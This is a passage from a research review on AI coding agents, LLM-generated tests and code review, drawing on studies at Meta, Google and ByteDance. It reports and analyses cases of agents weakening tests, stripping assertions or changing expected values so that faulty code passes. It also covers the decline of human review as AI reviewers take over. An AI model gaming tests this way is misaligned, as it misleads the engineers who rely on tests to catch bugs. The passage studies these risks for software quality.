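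Of the new tests in pull requests involving agents, 6.4% had no assertion in their own code, compared with 10.6% of those in other pull requests. Part of the gap may be because people tend to put checks in helper functions, which weren't counted. The figures also don't measure whether the assertions are strong or correct.

Milanese and colleagues looked for weakened tests by counting modified tests that lost every assertion. This happened to 458 tests in pull requests with agents (0.79% of the tests they modified) and 1,658 tests in other pull requests (0.49%), so the raw rate was about 1.6 times as high with agents. But the losses were concentrated in a few projects, and the statistical model estimated that in a typical project agents stripped tests far less often than others did. Milanese and colleagues draw no conclusion in either direction. Some of the losses may also be harmless, since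 a programmer can move a test's checks into a helper function.

Even a clear result would have covered only the crudest way of weakening tests, which is to reduce the number of assertions. An agent that changes an expected price from 90 to 100 leaves that number the same. The change is recorded as one assertion removed and one added, but in a typical project about 14% of modified tests had an assertion removed or rewritten, with or without an agent. That figure includes both proper and improper changes, and someone would have to read each edit alongside the project's requirements to tell them apart.

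Agents may also fail to change tests that need updating. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. This is consistent with an agent that works only until all tests pass, and so has no reason to examine tests that already do.

### An attempt to measure matching evidence

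In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu tried to measure whether a pull request contains a check that matches its change, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. They based their tool on the V-model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with its own kind of check. For example, a stated requirement needs evidence that the program satisfies it, and a change to a function's logic needs a unit test.

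The tool classified four such pairs, using a fixed rule for the unit-test pair and a language model for the other three. Dautovi and Wu applied it to 1,454 agent pull requests from AIDev, each matched with a human-written one of similar size and date from the same project. They had predicted that agents would more often leave a change without a matching check. In the tool's results, humans did so more often for all four pairs, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points, though one difference was not statistically significant.

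The tool behind this apparently good result for agents was unreliable. Dautovi and Wu had required it to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time on each pair, but it agreed between 4% and 60% of the time. The human labels were unreliable too. Two people labelled 25 pull requests, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

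The comparison with the fixed rule is more informative. Agents' pull requests differed in how often they linked an issue and included test files. After Dautovi and Wu adjusted for these differences and for size, the gaps shrank by 34% to 60%. The rule decides the unit-test pair without reading the description, and for that pair the remaining gap could have been zero. They conclude that the model's judgments partly reflected how well a pull request was presented. Human reviewers may make the same mistake, because an agent can produce a tidy description and a list of passing tests for any change, right or wrong.

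### AI reviewers in place of people

AI review is now common for code written by both agents and people. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, 41% of agents' pull requests and 35% of people's had comments only from AI. These figures are a snapshot from early 2025 and can't show whether AI reviews added to human reviews or replaced them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times,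 so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Silent human approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Any AI review | 19% | 84% |

Nearly all of the lost human reviews had comments. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, as before, but silently approved about twice as many pull requests. People seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for detailed review, and the extra work went to AI reviewers and to approvals without comment. As with open-source records, some silent approvals may have followed careful reading. But reading is unlikely to have kept pace, because each person had twice as many pull requests and the AI-written ones were larger than the rest.

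He et al. describe a single company that had unlimited access to AI tools and a public target, so other companies may have changed less. They report the decline in human review as a trend and don't try to isolate its cause. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, with more code produced and fewer human review comments per line. That ratio can fall just because the amount of code grows, but even then there are more lines that nobody has discussed.

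AI review doesn't seem to have eased the load on the remaining human reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who had adopted it were no less likely than those who hadn't to have trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews. They may have adopted it because they were already overloaded, so this doesn't prove that it fails to help.

An AI reviewer can probably find many of the faults a careful reader would, such as a missing assertion or a mock that replaces the code under test. It is less clear whether the AI can replace a person who knows what the shop wanted, especially if it sees only the pull request and not the shop's original request.

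At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that people later reverted and the rate of fixes after merging both stayed flat. This is some evidence that the code did not get much worse, but weaker evidence about the tests, because people don't revert or fix a test when its error goes unnoticed.

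## Company deployments: what engineers did with generated tests

Companies that build their own test generators know how many tests they showed to engineers and how many the engineers kept. Meta has published the most about this. Its tests came from purpose-built tools rather than general coding agents, but its engineers had the similar task of reading a test written by a language model and deciding whether it belonged in the project.

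### Tests that pass and add coverage

Alongside its deployments in late 2023, Meta developed TestGen-LLM, which adds tests to existing test files for Android apps. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe three filters that a test had to get through before a person saw it:

1. The test must build.
2. It must pass on five runs out of five, which removes flaky tests.
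3. It must raise line coverage above what the existing tests achieve.

The second filter discards every failing test, including any that exposes a bug. Alshahwan and colleagues explain that the tool could not distinguish a bug from a wrong assertion, and that a wrong assertion was the more likely cause. The loss could be considerable, since in a trial on 86 test classes, the tool produced a test that built for 75% of them but one that also passed reliably for only 57%.

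Engineers received the remaining tests as ordinary code changes, each with a report of the coverage it added, and decided whether to accept them into production. Most of these reviews happened during "test-a-thons", events where engineers set aside time for testing.

The paper's 73% acceptance rate leaves out tests that nobody reviewed. Over three events, the tool submitted 339 tests. Engineers accepted 196 (58%), rejected or abandoned 69, and did not review 61. The other 13 were withdrawn.

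Alshahwan and colleagues explain why engineers rejected five tests at the two Instagram events. Two tests had no assertion, two checked more than one thing, and one tested a trivial method. The tests without assertions had passed all three filters because running a method is enough to raise coverage.

### Tests aimed at privacy bugs

A later Meta tool, ACH, starts from a kind of bug that the company wants to prevent. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its use for privacy. A language model reads about an earlier privacy bug and writes mutants with similar bugs. The tool keeps the mutants that no existing test catches, and a second model call tries to remove those that behave exactly like the original. The model then writes a test from a prompt that describes the current code as "correct". The test must build, pass consistently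 on the current code and fail on the mutant.

ACH doesn't require a test to add coverage, and 277 of its 571 tests added none. Reviewers saw an example of the bug each test would catch, along with any coverage gain.

In December 2024, six engineers on Messenger and six on WhatsApp reviewed 191 of these tests. They decided whether to accept each test, as they would for any code change, and scored its relevance to privacy from 1 to 5. The WhatsApp engineers thought they could reasonably review 12 tests each, although several later asked for more. One pull request from an agent can easily contain more than that.

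The engineers accepted 140 tests (73%), but they judged only 36% of the tests they scored to be possibly or definitely related to privacy. Foster and colleagues concluded from the reviewers' comments that engineers accepted tests mostly for covering non-trivial code or a tricky corner case. The rejected tests tended to add no coverage, cover only trivial code or use an outdated style.

| Event | Tool | Submitted or reviewed | Accepted |
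|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November 2023 | TestGen-LLM | 17 | 16 (94%) |
| Instagram, December 2023 | TestGen-LLM | 42 | 36 (86%) |
| Facebook, December 2023 | TestGen-LLM | 280 | 144 (51%) |
| Messenger, December 2024 | ACH | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| WhatsApp, December 2024 | ACH | 91 | 50 (55%) |

These rates depend on more than the tests. The Facebook engineers got no special preparation, while two of the paper's authors looked at the tests for the second Instagram event before passing them on. WhatsApp engineers found ACH's tests at least as relevant to privacy as Messenger engineers did, but accepted far fewer. Foster and colleagues suggest the two teams may have different cultures. The apps also contain different code, so the tests may have differed in quality.

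### Why a wrong test is easy to accept

Neither paper lists a wrong expected result among the reasons for refusing a test. There may have been hardly any such tests, since most of the code was presumably right, or reviewers may not have checked the expected results. The acceptance rates can't show which explanation is right.

The filters can make a wrong test look good. Suppose the shop's faulty `total_due` function, which gives the discount only above 100 dollars, has just one test, for an order of 150. A model proposes two more tests, both for an order of exactly 100. The one that expects 90 is right, so it fails on the faulty code and TestGen-LLM discards it. The one that expects 100 passes five times and covers the line that returns the full price. The engineer therefore sees only the wrong test, with a note that it improves coverage. ACH would also keep the wrong test and discard the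 right one if its mutant changed `>` to `>=`.

Meta's filters let through only tests that pass, which can raise the share of tests that enforce a fault. In an experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, every program had a planted fault. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of all the generated tests enforced the fault, compared with 11% to 29% of those that passed on the faulty code.

Once a project has accepted a fault-enforcing test, it may be a long time before another test contradicts it. In the same experiment, tests written by the projects' developers later exposed the fault for 36% of the fault-enforcing tests in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

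Coverage also seems to influence reviewers directly. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), which draws on Meta's experience with ACH, reports that engineers were more likely to accept a test they considered irrelevant if it improved coverage. Improved coverage is a sensible reason to keep a test, but it doesn't show that the test is correct. The same paper reclassifies an ACH test as a "Strong Hardening Test" when an engineer accepts it into production, which makes acceptance part of the definition of a good test.

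### An 85% adoption rate

A tool called NL2Test has a better source of expected results, because a person supplies them. The person describes a scenario and its expected outcome, such as adding a hashtag to their favourites and then finding it on their profile, and records the network traffic while carrying out the scenario. The tool picks out the relevant requests and turns the expected outcome into assertions about the responses.

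*Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of an LLM-based test generation tool at a large internet company. Two of the researchers work at ByteDance. Between March and December 2025, the tool generated 3,196 tests, and engineers adopted 2,730 of them (85.4%). The paper treats this adoption rate as confirmation that the tests are functionally correct.

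Their own evaluation gives a reason to doubt this. They compared the tool's output for 51 scenarios with human-written tests. In 42 cases the two matched, in eight the generated test needed minor edits, and in one it was wrong. Six of the eight had missing or incorrect assertions. For a scenario in which a user searches for the game Dota2, the generated test checked only that the search returned something, while the human-written test also checked that "Dota2" appeared in the result's title. The weaker test would pass if the search returned the wrong game, and an engineer could adopt it without noticing the missing check.

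Adoption was lowest in parts of the business where tests were hard to run reliably. Engineers had to rewrite the assertions where content changed quickly. The tool often failed to identify the right steps for services that used unusual protocols, and one business line adopted none of its tests. You et al. also found that users would rather have a lower-quality draft that ran than a more accurate process that sometimes stopped halfway. Engineers may therefore have adopted tests for convenience as much as for correctness.

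Several teams reported that adopted tests later exposed real regressions, including errors in program logic. These reports are better evidence of the tests' value than the adoption rate, though the paper doesn't give the number of such cases.

Liang and colleagues recommend that companies report separately how many tests they generated, reviewed, revised, ran and adopted, with the time spent and the reasons for rejection at each stage. The number of assertions that engineers corrected before adopting a test would be especially useful, because an adoption rate doesn't show whether someone fixed a test's expected value or never read the test.

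### Tests that are supposed to fail

Meta's newest approach keeps failing tests, which TestGen-LLM discarded. When an engineer submits a change, the system looks for tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Either the change broke something or it was meant to alter the behaviour being tested, and an engineer has to decide which.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of generating such tests. The simpler method treats the change as a mutant and looks for a test that detects it. The other uses a model to infer what the change is for and what could go wrong, puts those errors into the old code as mutants, writes tests that catch them, and then runs the tests on the actual change. The second method found at least one failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% for the first.

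Nearly all of these failures were false alarms. For instance, some tests misused mocks, and others depended on implementation details that the change could legitimately alter. Meta filtered out false alarms using a set of rules and several language models acting as judges. Becker and colleagues found that they could safely discard the failures that the models scored lowest, which cut human screening by about 70%.

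People then decided which failures were worth raising. From mid-September to the end of October 2025, they messaged 41 engineers to ask whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight of these alerts (19.5%) revealed real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 were false alarms, even after all the screening. With only 41 cases, the true share of real bugs could plausibly be between 10% and 34%.

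Engineers said dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours, or about 20 minutes for each bug found. This estimate excludes the time Meta's engineers spent on screening, when they went through 600 failures by hand in October and November.

Engineers at Meta can usually answer quickly because they first see a short description of what changed, rather than the test code. They might read, for example, that an expression used to be true and is now false, and then say whether they expected that. Becker and colleagues warn that some questions take far longer, such as whether part of a large data structure should be in a different order.

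This method can catch unwanted changes, but it can miss a wanted change that the agent failed to make. Suppose the shop has offered the discount for years and an agent breaks it while tidying the code. The engineer would learn that an order of 100 used to cost 90 and now costs 100, and would probably see the mistake at once. But if the discount is new, an order of 100 cost 100 before the change and, because the agent misread the request, still does. No test of that order can pass on the old code and fail on the new, so the system would report nothing about it. It might instead report that the price of an order of 150 has fallen to 135, which is what the shop wanted.

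The engineers' answers can also be wrong, because an engineer who misread the request in the same way as the code's author will say that the new behaviour is intended. Becker and colleagues analysed the four serious bugs in depth, but don't report an independent check of the changes that engineers called intended.

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes a Google agent that has suggested fixes for failing tests since October 2025. The system triggered on about 2.57 million changes, but filters skipped 70% of them before the agent started work. The agent's instructions include updating a test's expected values as a possible fix. This is right when the requirement has changed, but in the discount example it would change the correct expected value from 90 to 100. The engineer would then get a finished fix to approve rather than a question about the failure.

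### Mutants in Google's code reviews

Google also uses mutants to show reviewers where tests are missing. When someone submits a change for review, a system mutates the changed lines and displays some of the surviving mutants next to the code. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) explains that the system picks these at random and limits them to an average of seven per file, so that developers don't get overwhelmed and stop using it. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to request a test, and the author can click "Not useful".

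Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied almost 15 million mutants from six years of this practice. They compared projects that used mutants with projects that had only coverage reports. They measured testing effort by counting the separate blocks of test code that people changed.

- Between the start and end of a review, the median change gained one block of edited test code in projects with mutants and none in the others.
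- The more often a file had shown mutants in the past, the more test code people changed along with it. The rank correlation was 0.90, compared with −0.24 for coverage reports.
- Mutants also became less likely to survive in files that had shown them more often (a correlation of −0.50), so the extra tests were catching more than the particular mutants that prompted them.

Projects chose whether to use mutants, so teams that cared more about testing may have been more likely to use them. Petrović and colleagues checked several other explanations, including the size of the changes, and none accounted for the results. The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because it is based on the average amount of test code at each level of exposure, which hides most of the variation between files. Still, the evidence that mutants prompt engineers to write more tests is fairly good.

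Petrović and colleagues also looked at 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had already fixed. For 1,043 of them (about 70%), at least one mutant survived the tests on the buggy code but not the tests that came with the fix. They conclude that showing the mutant earlier could have prevented the bug.

This is better read as an upper limit, because whoever wrote the test that killed the mutant had already found the bug and knew the right behaviour. Someone who saw the same mutant before the bug was known could have killed it with a test that recorded the faulty behaviour, as the wrong boundary test does for the discount. The researchers also generated every mutant they could for each line, whereas the system that engineers use generates only one. This difference probably matters less, because they found that tests usually kill either all the mutants on a line or none of them.

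Mutation testing mainly helps a reviewer know where to look, as when the surviving `>=` mutant pointed to an order of exactly 100. But if the reviewer clicks "Please fix" and leaves the expected price to an agent, the agent may add a test that expects 100, and the mutant will disappear from the review. Petrović and colleagues acknowledge that mutation testing can't show "whether the correct algorithm is implemented".

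### Which tests need a person's approval

The companies mostly required human approval for tests that would stay in the project. TestGen-LLM and ACH sent each test through Meta's normal code review. At Google, reviewers must approve a change before it enters the main code. NL2Test produces drafts for engineers to review.

Meta's rule is different for tests that it generates for one change and then discards. When Meta (2026) announced these tests, it promised "no test code review" and said that they require human review only when they catch a bug. People were more involved than this suggests in the trial by Becker and colleagues, since they decided which alerts to send and engineers had to answer the false ones too. But dropping review of the test code makes sense here, because a wrong assertion in a temporary test wastes a few minutes of someone's time or misses a bug once, while one in a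 permanent test can keep a bug in place for years.

In one month, 7,987 of the 8,797 tests that the same system generated passed on the new code, and Becker and colleagues propose keeping tests like these permanently. A passing test may have recorded a bug in the change as expected behavior, so Meta would need to review any tests it keeps, though it can leave the temporary ones unreviewed.

These procedures establish who approves a permanent test, but they don't require that person to compare its expected values with a written request. The ACH reviewers came closest to having a specific question to answer about each test, namely whether it had anything to do with privacy.
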